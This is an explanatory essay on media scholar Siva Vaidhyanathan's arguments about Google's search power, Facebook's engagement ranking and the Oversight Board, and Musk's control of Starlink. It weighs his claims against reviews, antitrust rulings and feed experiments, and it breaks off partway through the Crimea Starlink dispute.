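# Siva Vaidhyanathan on AI hype and the power of technology companies

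## Who Vaidhyanathan is and what he argued about Google

Siva Vaidhyanathan is an American media scholar and cultural historian who writes about technology companies' power over what people read, know and say in public. He is the Robertson Professor of Media Studies at the University of Virginia and directs its Center for Media and Citizenship. He reported for daily newspapers in Texas, earned a doctorate in American studies at the University of Texas at Austin in 1999, and taught at New York University and elsewhere until 2007.

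His first books, *Copyrights and Copywrongs* (2001) and *The Anarchist in the Library* (2004), deal with copyright and the control of digital culture. *The Googlization of Everything (And Why We Should Worry)* came out in 2011, and *Antisocial Media*, about Facebook, in 2018. Much of his writing is for general readers. He has been a columnist for *The Guardian* and *Slate*, and with the historian William Hitchcock he has hosted *Democracy in Danger*, a podcast about pressures on democratic government. His later subjects include Elon Musk's companies and generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that are trained on large collections of existing work to produce text or images.

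From September 2007, Vaidhyanathan posted drafts of his Google book on a blog, The Googlization of Everything (2009), and asked readers for help. Above one chapter he complained, "This is too American in its voice and perspective." His reasoning is often easiest to follow on the blog.

### From ranking to belief

Vaidhyanathan uses "Googlization" to mean the spread of Google's methods and priorities into how people find, rank and value information. The methods start with PageRank, the formula on which Larry Page and Sergey Brin built the search engine. Vaidhyanathan explains it with a search for "shoe store". The software collects pages that contain the phrase and ranks them by how many other pages link to them, giving more weight to links from pages that are themselves heavily linked. It uses popularity as a proxy for quality, so nobody at Google has to read the pages. Page and Brin took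 the idea from citation analysis, which measures a scholarly article by how often other articles cite it, and Vaidhyanathan grants that it worked very well on the web. Rival engines at the time sold good placement or had staff decide which sites deserved a listing.

Vaidhyanathan doesn't object to people using such a list to shop for shoes, but he worries about people who use the same kind of list to learn about the world. Parsons (2011), in *Review of The Googlization of Everything*, quotes his warning that if Google is the main way people get around the internet, its preference for popular pages over accurate ones, and for established sites over new ones, will shape what people notice and value.

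Biased search results influence people because people trust them. *The Googlisation of Everything* (Bruns, 2009) contains notes on a keynote that Vaidhyanathan gave to internet researchers in Milwaukee that October. He told them that people treat the top results as the best ones, although the order may differ tomorrow or in another city, and that many cannot tell a paid link from an ordinary one. Their searches then affect the results that the next person sees, so the pages at the top tend to stay there. He described the outcome as a pragmatic sort of truth, one that works for now and stays open to revision. But the links that count as votes for a page may express contempt or just help readers get around a site, and people who know the web well have more influence over the results than people who don't.

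The claim that rankings embody judgments has held up well. In "Don't Be Evil," an August 2011 review of the book in The New Republic, Evgeny Morozov, a critic of internet utopianism, describes a man in Italy who found that Google's Autocomplete added "conman" and "fraud" to searches for his name. Google argued that it should not be liable because an algorithm had predicted the words from other people's searches, but the court ordered it to remove them. The further claim, that rankings change what a whole public believes, needs evidence about how much people rely on Google compared with everything else they read and watch. Parsons complains that by the end of the book a reader still doesn't know whether the premise of that conditional is true, and Facebook was already an obvious competitor for people's attention.

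### Who buys and who is sold

"We are not Google's customers," Vaidhyanathan writes in the book's best-known lines, which Soar (2011) quotes in *It knows*. "We are its product." He argues that Google sells people's fancies and preferences to advertisers.

Vaidhyanathan (2009) describes the exchange between Google and its users in a draft posted in May of that year. Users give Google a record of their searches and clicks, and get dozens of good services without paying cash. Google uses the data to improve its results, which keeps users coming back, and to work out which people are likely to want which products. It then sells advertisers space beside those people's searches. He compares users to cattle, whose owner has reason to keep them healthy but not to make them comfortable. He immediately qualifies the comparison, because the product is the record of users' choices rather than the users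 themselves. That record has value only in the aggregate, he argues, so nobody at Google much cares what he in particular looked up.

The slogan is slightly inaccurate if taken literally. Vaidhyanathan reports in the same draft that Google promised not to share personal information with outside companies without consent, except to meet legal demands or with its own contractors. Advertisers paid to target users but did not receive their personal information. The point about incentives still holds. A company that earns its money from advertisers will look after users as far as it must to keep them, but when the two groups' interests conflict, such as over how much data to record or how long to keep it, the advertisers have more influence. He also worries that Google could change its privacy policy, or a less scrupulous company could buy it, after the records had already been collected.

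### Public failure and techno-fundamentalism

Vaidhyanathan argues that so much of this work fell to one company because of "public failure", a term he models on the economists' "market failure". A market fails when private firms will not supply something that people need. A public failure happens when the state neglects or underfunds a task that people still expect to be done, and a firm takes it over and turns it to its own advantage. The state need not have been bad at the job, and in the book he stresses cases where governments had deliberately run down a service that the public still expected to work.

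According to *Search and Destroy*, a review in *Bookforum* (Petersen, 2011), Vaidhyanathan explains why Walmart responded better to Hurricane Katrina than FEMA, the US disaster agency, by pointing to the political crony whom the Bush administration had put in charge of FEMA. People usually conclude from the comparison that companies are more capable than governments. His main example from Google's own business is its scanning of library books, which he thinks libraries and universities should have done jointly, with public money. He proposes a "Human Knowledge Project" to do it, citing the publicly funded Human Genome Project as a precedent.

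Vaidhyanathan argued that all this looked natural because of "techno-fundamentalism", his name for the faith that new technology will solve social problems, including those that earlier technology caused. In the 2009 keynote, as Bruns reports it, he accused Google of this kind of hubris and said the company draws users into the same belief. He thought its motto, "Don't be evil", was part of the problem because it encouraged people to rely on a company's good character. He said companies should do what companies do within the law, and people who dislike the result should change the law. In the 2011 book, he extended the criticism to society as a whole, pairing techno-fundamentalism with "market fundamentalism" as a shared habit of mind that leads people to treat a menu of options as freedom. In a 2018 essay for *The New Yorker*, he applied the term to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder.

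Confidence in a technology is sometimes just a conclusion from evidence, which makes the term "techno-fundamentalist" difficult to apply. Early users of Google had evidence because, as Vaidhyanathan himself says, it found things that older engines missed. Calling a belief techno-fundamentalist requires showing that it goes beyond what the tool has done, for example from "this finds web pages well" to "this company should organize the world's knowledge". Google's mission statement made the second claim in nearly those words, so the term fits that statement, but it doesn't fit everyone who liked the search engine.

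Reviewers who shared his worries still found the political half of his argument underdeveloped. Petersen notes that Vaidhyanathan calls real competition in search almost impossible to imagine but doesn't explain why, and that he ignores the computing power a small firm could rent, from Amazon among others, to grow without building its own server farms. Petersen also asks why scanning books should be a public task but running a search engine should not. The book doesn't discuss the shared web index that Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia had proposed, which any search company could use. In The New Republic, Morozov complains that a Human Knowledge Project, however admirable, would do nothing about the surveillance Vaidhyanathan describes.

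### One case worked through: the university

In his draft chapter on universities, Vaidhyanathan writes that they let Google set the terms as it moved into library databases, search interfaces and email, at a time when their public support was falling and their costs were rising. Students had also come to search Google first. He cites a summary of two British studies in which 45 percent of students chose Google as their main search tool and 10 percent went first to the library catalogue. Starting with Google changed what students expected of other tools, so library databases that were better but harder to use put them off.

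Google Scholar, the company's index of academic work, ranks articles partly by citations. But researchers may cite an article heavily because a field rests on it or because they think it is wrong, and citation counts don't distinguish the two. They also favor the sciences over the humanities, where much of the most influential work is in books. German scholarship fared badly in Scholar's results too. When Vaidhyanathan searched for "human genome project", the first page held articles about the project, some by its leading figures, but none of the science done with its database. If universities use Scholar's rankings to measure a scholar's influence, the rankings begin to affect who gets a job. Universities have then adopted Google's way of valuing information, which is what Vaidhyanathan means by googlization.

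The argument is plausible, but its weakest step is the one about students. To his credit, Vaidhyanathan reports a 2007 study at St. Mary's College in California in which only about one student in ten went first to Yahoo or Google, while most began with course readings or the library's website. He also relies on a 2008 paper in *Science*, which found that researchers cited fewer and newer articles as journals moved online between 1998 and 2005. Google Scholar appeared only in 2004, so that finding is about online journals in general, and his claim that Google worsens the effect is a guess.

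Vaidhyanathan's remedy is more librarians and better teaching about sources. Parsons replies that library search tools also demand a good deal of training, yet Vaidhyanathan condemns Google's privacy settings because only skilled people can use them. He can't easily excuse one and condemn the other unless he says that librarians deserve trust and Google doesn't. That claim about institutions may well be true, but Parsons thinks Vaidhyanathan assumes it.

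### "It gives people what they want"

The most hostile review, Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2011), appeared on a libertarian policy blog, and it contains the best objection to the book. People use Google because it serves them well. Nobody makes them, they can switch off most of the tracking, and a critic who calls their choices empty owes them an account of who should choose instead. The reviewer hears an old condescension in the argument, the kind that explains ordinary people's preferences as a trick played on them. Economists of politics, the reviewer adds, have a "public failure" of their own to set beside Vaidhyanathan's: governments fall short of the public interest too, often because the companies they regulate capture them. And no planner would have designed Wikipedia. (Wikipedia is an awkward example for a defense of markets, since volunteers write it and a charity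 runs it, but it does count against central planning.)

The core of this objection stands, but part of it targets a position Vaidhyanathan doesn't hold. He says in the drafts that he is generally pleased with Google, and he told the Milwaukee audience that users were as much to blame as the company. The historian Jonathan Prude, in his AAUP review *Coming into the Cybercountry*, reads the book as a sermon asking people to notice what they are doing, not as a call to abolish Google.

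In 2009 Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, said on television that privacy was a trade-off, that Google should make the terms clear, and that it would then leave the matter to "user choice". Vaidhyanathan objects that this leaves out the effect of defaults. His evidence comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein. When American employees had to sign up for a retirement plan at work, more than 40 percent either failed to enroll or paid in too little to get their employer's full contribution. When employers enrolled them automatically but left them just as free to opt out, enrollment reached 98 percent within six months.

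Google set its defaults to collect as much data as possible. Users had to click through three pages to change them, and only those already worried would go looking. Opting out also made the service worse, which Google mentioned only vaguely. Nearly everyone keeps the default settings, but Vaidhyanathan argues that this is poor evidence that they chose them. He doesn't expect any company to set better defaults on its own, and thinks they would have to come from the state or from groups of firms under pressure from consumers. In the book he adds that people build such services into their daily lives so quickly that they never consider the possible downsides of depending on them.

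This is a good answer to Mayer but only a partial answer to the libertarian reviewer. Because of inertia, we can learn little about people's wishes from the settings they leave alone, but that doesn't mean they want something else. Many users might have accepted the tracking in return for better results if asked plainly, and Vaidhyanathan's draft has no figures on this. The draft also doesn't cover users' initial choice of Google, which was quite deliberate for early users. That choice became less deliberate once phones and browsers came with Google as the preinstalled search engine, and a court has since heard a great deal of evidence about this.

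### The search antitrust case

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in general search and search advertising. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026), he found that Google shared revenue with browser and device makers only if they made its search engine the exclusive default, and that these deals closed off a substantial share of the market to rivals.

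Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025. He barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share certain search-index and user-interaction data with rivals and offer them its search results and text ads, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals were not exclusive.

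Both sides appealed. Google argues in its brief that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The libertarian reviewer raised the same objection. The states want the payments to end. Otherwise, they argue, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. In October 2026 the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9.

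If the finding survives, it supports Vaidhyanathan on one point. Google paid heavily to be the default search engine, which it would have had little reason to do if quality alone determined which search engine people used. Quality may still explain much of Google's share, since a company can have the better product and also pay to keep people from trying others.

The defaults in the case differ somewhat from those Vaidhyanathan wrote about. Mehta considered which search engine opens on a phone and the harm to competing companies, while Vaidhyanathan was concerned with the privacy settings inside Google's services and how a ranked list affects people's sense of what is true. A finding of monopoly doesn't resolve either of his concerns. In one respect the remedy runs counter to them, because it gives more companies some of the record of what people search for and click on, even with safeguards.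 The remedy could succeed under antitrust law even if a rival used that data to take half of Google's traffic, ranked pages by popularity and turned on its own tracking by default.

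## Facebook, democracy and the limits of self-regulation

In *Antisocial Media: How Facebook Disconnects Us and Undermines Democracy* (2018), Vaidhyanathan turned from Google, which ranks web pages, to Facebook, which ranks what people's friends, relatives and political allies post. He doesn't think anyone at Facebook planned to disconnect people or undermine democracy, and he describes Mark Zuckerberg as a sincere man with little sense of history. He argues, in the book's best-known line, that "the problem with Facebook is Facebook," meaning that the harm comes from the service working as intended.

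### From attention to scale

Facebook, like Google, earns its money from advertisers, so it needs people to come back often. In *It's no accident that Facebook is so addictive* (2018), Vaidhyanathan explained to the political scientist Henry Farrell how it gets them to return. He said Facebook's engineers took up Stanford researchers' idea that a product can work like a game, giving people enough reward to return but never enough to satisfy them. He compares Facebook to a slot machine. People get a little pleasure from using it and feel a little anxious when they stay away. Each visit also adds to the record of behavior that the company uses to choose posts and target ads.

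Vaidhyanathan thinks Facebook would like to maximize something close to happiness, but nobody can count happiness, so the company counts clicks, shares, likes and comments, which it calls "engagement". Posts with more engagement rank higher and reach more people. If someone posts a false warning about a vaccine and hundreds of people comment to correct it, the software counts the corrections as engagement and shows the warning more widely. He told Publishers Weekly at the *London Book Fair 2018* that puppy pictures do well under this system, but so do hate speech and conspiracy theories.

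The same records let a political campaign send a different message to each small group of voters. UW Information School's *Siva Vaidhyanathan* (2019) gives his example from 2016, when Donald Trump's campaign reminded men of Haitian descent in Florida that Bill Clinton had not kept a promise of hurricane aid to Haiti. Opponents can see and answer a television ad, but they may never see an ad like this one, which soon disappears. Vaidhyanathan says a healthy republic needs both deliberation about policy and motivation to act, and he thinks targeted ads favor motivation. These ads also draw money away from newspapers and broadcasters, especially local ones.

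Facebook's size makes all of this very hard to police. In a 2018 interview with ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog about competition, Vaidhyanathan said the service had 2.2 billion users writing in almost 200 languages. He thought it impossible to build software that understood the context of posts in all of them. Hiring people to review posts is also difficult. In Myanmar, Facebook was looking for Burmese speakers to catch propaganda against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. But most of the Buddhist majority supported the violence against them, he said, so the company would have to rely on dissidents whom the government already distrusted.

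### Evidence and inference

Vaidhyanathan's description of how Facebook worked is well supported. The company ranked posts by engagement, and campaigns bought narrowly targeted ads. For more than five years, it also gave users' data to thousands of outside developers, including Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and researchers working for Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that later worked for Trump. Farrell notes that Vaidhyanathan doubts some of the claims about what Cambridge Analytica achieved with the data.

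Vaidhyanathan mostly infers Facebook's effects on voters and democracies. The Haitian ads are evidence of what Trump's campaign tried to do, but not of whether anyone didn't vote because of them. Gorwa (2019), in *The Last of the Unicorns*, quotes his charge that Facebook is "complicit in the rise of nationalists" from Trump to Narendra Modi, and objects that he presents open questions about polarization, fake news and addiction as settled. Hsu (2019), in *Siva Vaidhyanathan, Antisocial Media*, says he "uses assertions of harm more than evidence". A friendlier reviewer, Kennedy, in *Facing Up to the Damage Wrought by Facebook*, finds it awkward that Trump preferred Twitter, since Vaidhyanathan describes him as almost made for Facebook.

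In 2018 it was hard to do much better, because outsiders couldn't change Facebook's feed to see what happened, though some could in 2020.

### Experiments on the feed

During the 2020 US election, Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in 2021) let academics run experiments on users who agreed to take part. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the company could reject an experiment's design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the results.

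Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that Facebook traps people among those who agree with them. The median American user got about half of all posts from politically like-minded sources and 15 percent from sources on the other side, though only about 7 percent of posts were about politics. In a three-month experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers cut the share of like-minded posts from 54 to 36 percent for a randomly chosen group. Those users saw fewer uncivil posts and less from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. On eight attitude measures chosen in advance, including dislike of the other party, the researchers found no effect and could rule out one larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which would itself be small.

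That experiment doesn't quite test Vaidhyanathan's mechanism, because the people whose angry corrections spread the vaccine post are not like-minded. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) came closer in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, where they replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which supports his account of what the ranking is for. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what his account would suggest. After three months their polarization had not changed significantly.

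Critics later found a problem with the comparison. In early November 2020, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed to push down unreliable election news. A team led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that these cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 percent, Courthouse News reports. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. The episode also counts against Vaidhyanathan's claim, in the ProMarket interview, that everything Facebook had proposed in the past year was "cosmetic", because it shows that the company could reduce misinformation substantially when it chose to. But the changes were temporary, and nothing obliged Facebook to keep them.

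Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without a platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and re-sorted the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. Moving such posts down warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

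The largest such study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) by Stray, Baker and colleagues, gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some got the normal feeds and others got one of five alternatives, which for instance promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or added reliable news. Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the change is equivalent to reversing two or three years of growth. Facebook users spent about 22 seconds a day less on the site, while X users spent about 19 seconds more. If those figures held at full scale, a less divisive feed would cost Facebook little, and Vaidhyanathan's view that the business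 model rules out serious reform would look too strong.

None of this shows that Facebook made Americans hate each other, and the null results on Facebook itself should lower confidence that its ranking was a main cause. But those results can't settle the matter, because most participants had used Facebook for years, and turning off a cause may not undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues that offers some evidence of this. People who switched from a chronological to a ranked feed moved toward more conservative opinions, but people who switched the other way did not move back. One reason was that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Neither switch changed how much people disliked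 the other party.

Experiments on individuals also miss anything that happens to everyone at once. If politicians become more aggressive because aggression spreads, or a local paper closes because its advertisers have left, the treatment and control groups are both affected. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no effect on their attitudes. Vaidhyanathan's complaint about those ads was that the rest of the public couldn't see and answer them, which a survey of the people who received them can't test.

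### Remedies and Sacasas's objection

Vaidhyanathan wants governments to separate Facebook from Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus, its virtual-reality business. Each company would then hold less personal data, and dissatisfied users and advertisers could switch to a real competitor. He also wants data protection as strong as Europe's. He expected neither in the United States soon, and doubted antitrust action would come in his lifetime. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to undo the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases, but a federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. Even a successful breakup would not have solved all the problems he identified, since an independent Instagram would still have sold ads and ranked posts to hold users' attention.

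Vaidhyanathan does not believe people can influence Facebook by deleting their accounts. "You and I have no influence as Facebook users," he said in a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *The politics of Facebook and what to do about it*. "But as citizens, we do." Gorwa responds by citing the boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula, which lasted seven years and helped change the company's conduct. Vaidhyanathan could accept that example, because he objects to private decisions being called boycotts. He told ProMarket that a real boycott needs organization, a target and a goal.

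Vaidhyanathan puts his long-term hope in schools, libraries, universities and better habits of public argument. In *How Facebook Deforms Us* (2018), an essay in The New Atlantis, L. M. Sacasas accepts nearly all of his account of the problem but argues that it undermines this solution. Sacasas follows Aristotle in saying that people become what they repeatedly do. On this view, people who spend years on Facebook learn to want publicity and to care little about privacy, and these same people would have to build and defend the new norms. Facebook would keep weakening the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. Sacasas also points out that Vaidhyanathan dismisses most regulation as unlikely to make a significant difference, then three pages later tells readers to "turn to regulation around the world".

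The objection is strong against the hope for better habits but weaker against the legal remedies. A data protection law needs a legislative majority only once, and it binds people whether or not they care about privacy. Still, Vaidhyanathan says that only a political movement could win such laws, and a movement needs people who care. Sacasas's premise is also open to doubt. If Facebook forms character that deeply, one might expect three months of a very different feed to have some effect on people's attitudes, and it didn't. But character may take longer than three months to change.

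Sacasas suggests that more people should leave Facebook. Vaidhyanathan stayed, and argued in the book that it had probably been good for individuals, since otherwise they would have quit. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument about Google, where he refused to treat people's failure to change a setting as proof that they liked it.

### A court with a small jurisdiction

Vaidhyanathan's general case against self-regulation, in which a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules in place of binding law, goes back to his complaint about "Don't be evil". In *Antisocial Media*, as Kennedy describes it, he sets out two American ideas of what a company is for: that it should only make money for shareholders, or that it should also do good. He puts Zuckerberg in the second camp. Both ideas leave out elected government, so citizens end up hoping for better executives. But shareholders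 limit what even a well-meaning executive can do. Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket that Zuckerberg couldn't willingly break up Facebook without violating his duty to them.

The Oversight Board was Facebook's most ambitious attempt at self-regulation. Zuckerberg first suggested something "almost like a Supreme Court" in April 2018, just before he testified to Congress, and the company named the first members in May 2020. Users can appeal Facebook's decisions about posts to the Board, and Facebook can also refer cases. Facebook promised to obey the Board's ruling on each post, but when the Board recommends a change to the rules, the company only has to reply in public.

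Days after the Board's members were announced, Vaidhyanathan published "Facebook and the Folly of Self-Regulation" in *Wired*. ArtsJournal's *The New Facebook Review Board Will Have No Influence Over Anything* quotes his claim that the Board would have "no influence over anything that really matters in the world." It could hear appeals only about posts Facebook had removed, not about harmful posts it had left up. It had no authority over advertising or over policy for Facebook Groups, where he thought much of the most dangerous material was. Most important, it had no control over the algorithms that decide which posts spread.

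His point about posts left up was true when he wrote it but went out of date within a year. Users have been able to appeal over such posts since April 2021, according to *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024), a long study by a Stanford law professor. The Board used this power in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a 2026 decision that overruled Meta's choice to leave up a deepfake of a local politician containing hate speech against refugees. The Board also ordered the removal of a second deepfake, of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

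He was right about the other three powers, as Douek's list of what lay outside the Board's remit in 2024 shows. The list includes advertising, groups, accounts, the design of the platforms and "amplification", the role of algorithms in spreading posts. Douek saw few signs that Meta would extend the remit further. The Board has since gained some say over accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board said an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process.

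The case of Donald Trump, the Board's biggest, shows the extent and limits of its power. Facebook suspended Trump in January 2021 after the attack on the Capitol and asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook had made it indefinite, a penalty not in its rules, and gave it six months to choose a proper one. Facebook settled on two years and let Trump back in early 2023. Vaidhyanathan had named control over ranking as the most important power the Board lacked. When the Board asked during its review how far Facebook's algorithms and features had amplified Trump's posts after the election, Facebook declined to answer.

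In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States, let users write corrective notes instead, and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The Oversight Board had no vote on the changes. In April it criticized Meta for announcing them hastily and for not saying whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board's job is largely to check whether Meta has followed its own policies and values, so Meta can change much of what the Board enforces by rewriting the policies.

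### The Board's defenders and its critics

The Board had serious defenders from the start. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook's Oversight Board deserves time to succeed* (2020) excerpts a commentary by David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on free expression, who argued that the Board deserved time but also asked how far it would go against the company's business interests. Michael McConnell, a former federal judge and one of the Board's co-chairs, thought Facebook had too much power and hoped to "bring some discipline to that process," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump*.

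Douek made the fullest argument for such a body in *Verified Accountability* (2019). Governments are badly placed to decide which posts stay up, because they have reasons to silence their critics and can't keep pace with millions of decisions a day. Platforms may also want to ban things that a government shouldn't, such as spam or nudity. Douek would therefore let companies write and apply the rules, have an independent body hear appeals, and use the law to check that companies do what they say.

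This is a good reply to anyone who wants the state to moderate posts, but Vaidhyanathan's main remedies don't involve that. A government can limit what data a company collects, or stop it from buying its competitors, without ruling on a single post. The dispute is partly about whether the Board makes such laws less likely. In 2020, Columbia Journalism Review's *The Tow Center COVID-19 Newsletter* carried the claim that it does, describing the Board as a signal that "gives lawmakers an excuse not to regulate". The claim is hard to test because Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law long before the Board existed.

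The Oversight Board's record is less impressive than it first looks. By its 2024 annual report, the Board had made 317 recommendations. *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* puts 74 percent of them in a category that covers those Meta has carried out, those in progress and those Meta describes as work it already does. Social Media Today later reported a similar figure, 75 percent, simply as the share Meta had "implemented". Some changes were real, such as Meta's decision to begin labeling AI-made content.

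By 2024 Douek had become one of the Board's most careful critics. The article grants that the Board is independent, that it has won reforms activists had sought for years, and that it has forced some information out of a secretive company. But it argues that the Board counts the recommendations Meta accepts without finding out whether they help users, and cites international human rights law without explaining what that law, written for governments, requires of a company. It also argues that the Board avoids definite answers in the hardest cases, which it was created to decide. The Board's decision to send Trump's penalty back to Facebook fits this last criticism, although the Board was arguably right to make the company write a rule before applying it.

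Courts and journalists have nonetheless come to treat the Board much like a real tribunal. Douek compares it to the courts that some authoritarian rulers keep, which are fairly independent but have no jurisdiction over what matters most to the ruler. Such a court can do honest work and still make the ruler look more accountable than he is. This is close to the objection Vaidhyanathan made in 2020, now supported by four years of evidence.

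A dispute in October 2026 followed the same pattern. The Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about how Meta had handled Brazil's elections and an Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the material, while critics suspected suppression. The Board could complain publicly but could not make Meta change the systems involved.

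The EU's Digital Services Act now gives European users another route, letting them take disputes to certified outside bodies. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers Facebook and five other platforms, including TikTok and YouTube. The Centre accepts disputes about posts left up, suspended accounts and, unlike the Board as Douek described it, the removal of whole Groups.

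## Elon Musk, Starlink and private control of infrastructure

In *Elon Musk's Real Threat to Democracy Isn't What You Think*, published in *The Nation* in December, Vaidhyanathan (2023) argued that Musk's real power came from Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his rocket company, SpaceX. Google and Facebook affect what people find once they are online, but Musk could "turn the digital tap on and off at will". Vaidhyanathan was less worried about Twitter, now X, which Musk had bought in 2022. It had never been among the biggest social networks, and he thought Musk was wrecking it anyway.

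Starlink's satellites fly in low orbit and connect to small receivers on the ground, or on ships, planes and drones. The company can limit service to set areas, which is called geofencing. Starlink matters most where nobody has laid fast cables, as in much of inland Canada and Australia, or where a war has cut them. Vaidhyanathan grants that it works well there and is reasonably priced by American standards.

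### The three layers

Vaidhyanathan divides the media into three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, meaning the cables, routers and satellites that carry data. A few companies such as Comcast and AT&T control most of it in the United States. Above it are applications, where Google and Facebook largely determine what people see and treat as relevant. The top layer is content, meaning articles and videos. He says content is the only layer with much competition left, yet regulators watch it most closely, a habit from when critics worried about who owned the television networks.

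A company at any layer can spy on users or slow down material it dislikes. Vaidhyanathan thinks the owner of the infrastructure can do this most effectively, because its customers have few alternatives. A Facebook user can switch to another service over the same connection, but Starlink may be the only fast connection available to someone in the Australian outback.

Vaidhyanathan's argument is strongest about the power to cut people off. It is weaker about surveillance, because most web traffic is now encrypted. A carrier can usually see which sites a customer visits but not what they read or write there, whereas Google and Facebook can see in detail what people do on their services. The contrast between layers is also hard to reconcile with his earlier work on Google, in which he stressed how rarely people change default settings. One of his examples of regulators concentrating on content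 is the government's antitrust suit against Google, which belongs to the application layer.

Vaidhyanathan traces the problem to the 1990s, when the United States used trade negotiations to make sure private companies built most of the world's digital infrastructure. He calls this "a colossal mistake" because it made privacy, security and diversity of viewpoint afterthoughts. His reasoning resembles his older idea of public failure, though he doesn't use the term here.

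Musk's SpaceX now owns businesses in two of the layers, since it has both Starlink, a global network, and X, an application people use over that network. His AI company, xAI, acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Starlink's size

When Vaidhyanathan wrote, Starlink had launched more than 5,000 satellites and served more than 60 countries, and Musk planned to have 42,000 satellites in orbit. In August 2026, Musk told investors that the service reached 170 markets, according to a SpaceX transcript (2026). The network then had about 9,600 satellites, roughly 75 percent of all active maneuverable satellites, according to GeekWire. By the end of September, it had 11,100 in orbit, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*.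 Keith (2026) reports that Starlink has reached 13.6 million consumer subscribers.

Vaidhyanathan's phrase "stranglehold on the global Internet" was an exaggeration in 2023 and still is. Billions of people are online, so Starlink's 13.6 million subscriptions are a small share even if each serves a whole household. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk said in August that Starlink might someday carry most of the world's internet, but it is far from doing so. Vaidhyanathan's argument doesn't depend on a global stranglehold, though, because a network with a small share of the world's users can still be the only one available to a remote town or an army under bombardment.

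### Crimea and Kherson

Ukraine quickly came to rely on Starlink. A few days into Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for the service on Twitter, and Musk confirmed about 12 hours later that it was active, according to CSIS's *Bridging the Gap*. Vaidhyanathan notes that NATO governments and private donors supplied most of the receivers.

Vaidhyanathan's main evidence of the danger is a dispute about Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. In September 2023, news outlets reported a story from Walter Isaacson's new biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones set out to attack the Russian fleet. The drones then lost their connection and washed ashore, as Snopes (2023) recounts.

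Musk replied that the areas had never been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything," according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then corrected himself in two posts, quoted in a CNN story on KTVZ. He wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk refused when they asked him to turn it on. Isaacson had also mistakenly thought that Musk made the policy that night, but Musk now said he had only reaffirmed an existing one. CNN and *The Washington Post* also issued corrections. The *Post* wrote that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*. This doesn't quite match Musk's statement that coverage had never been active.

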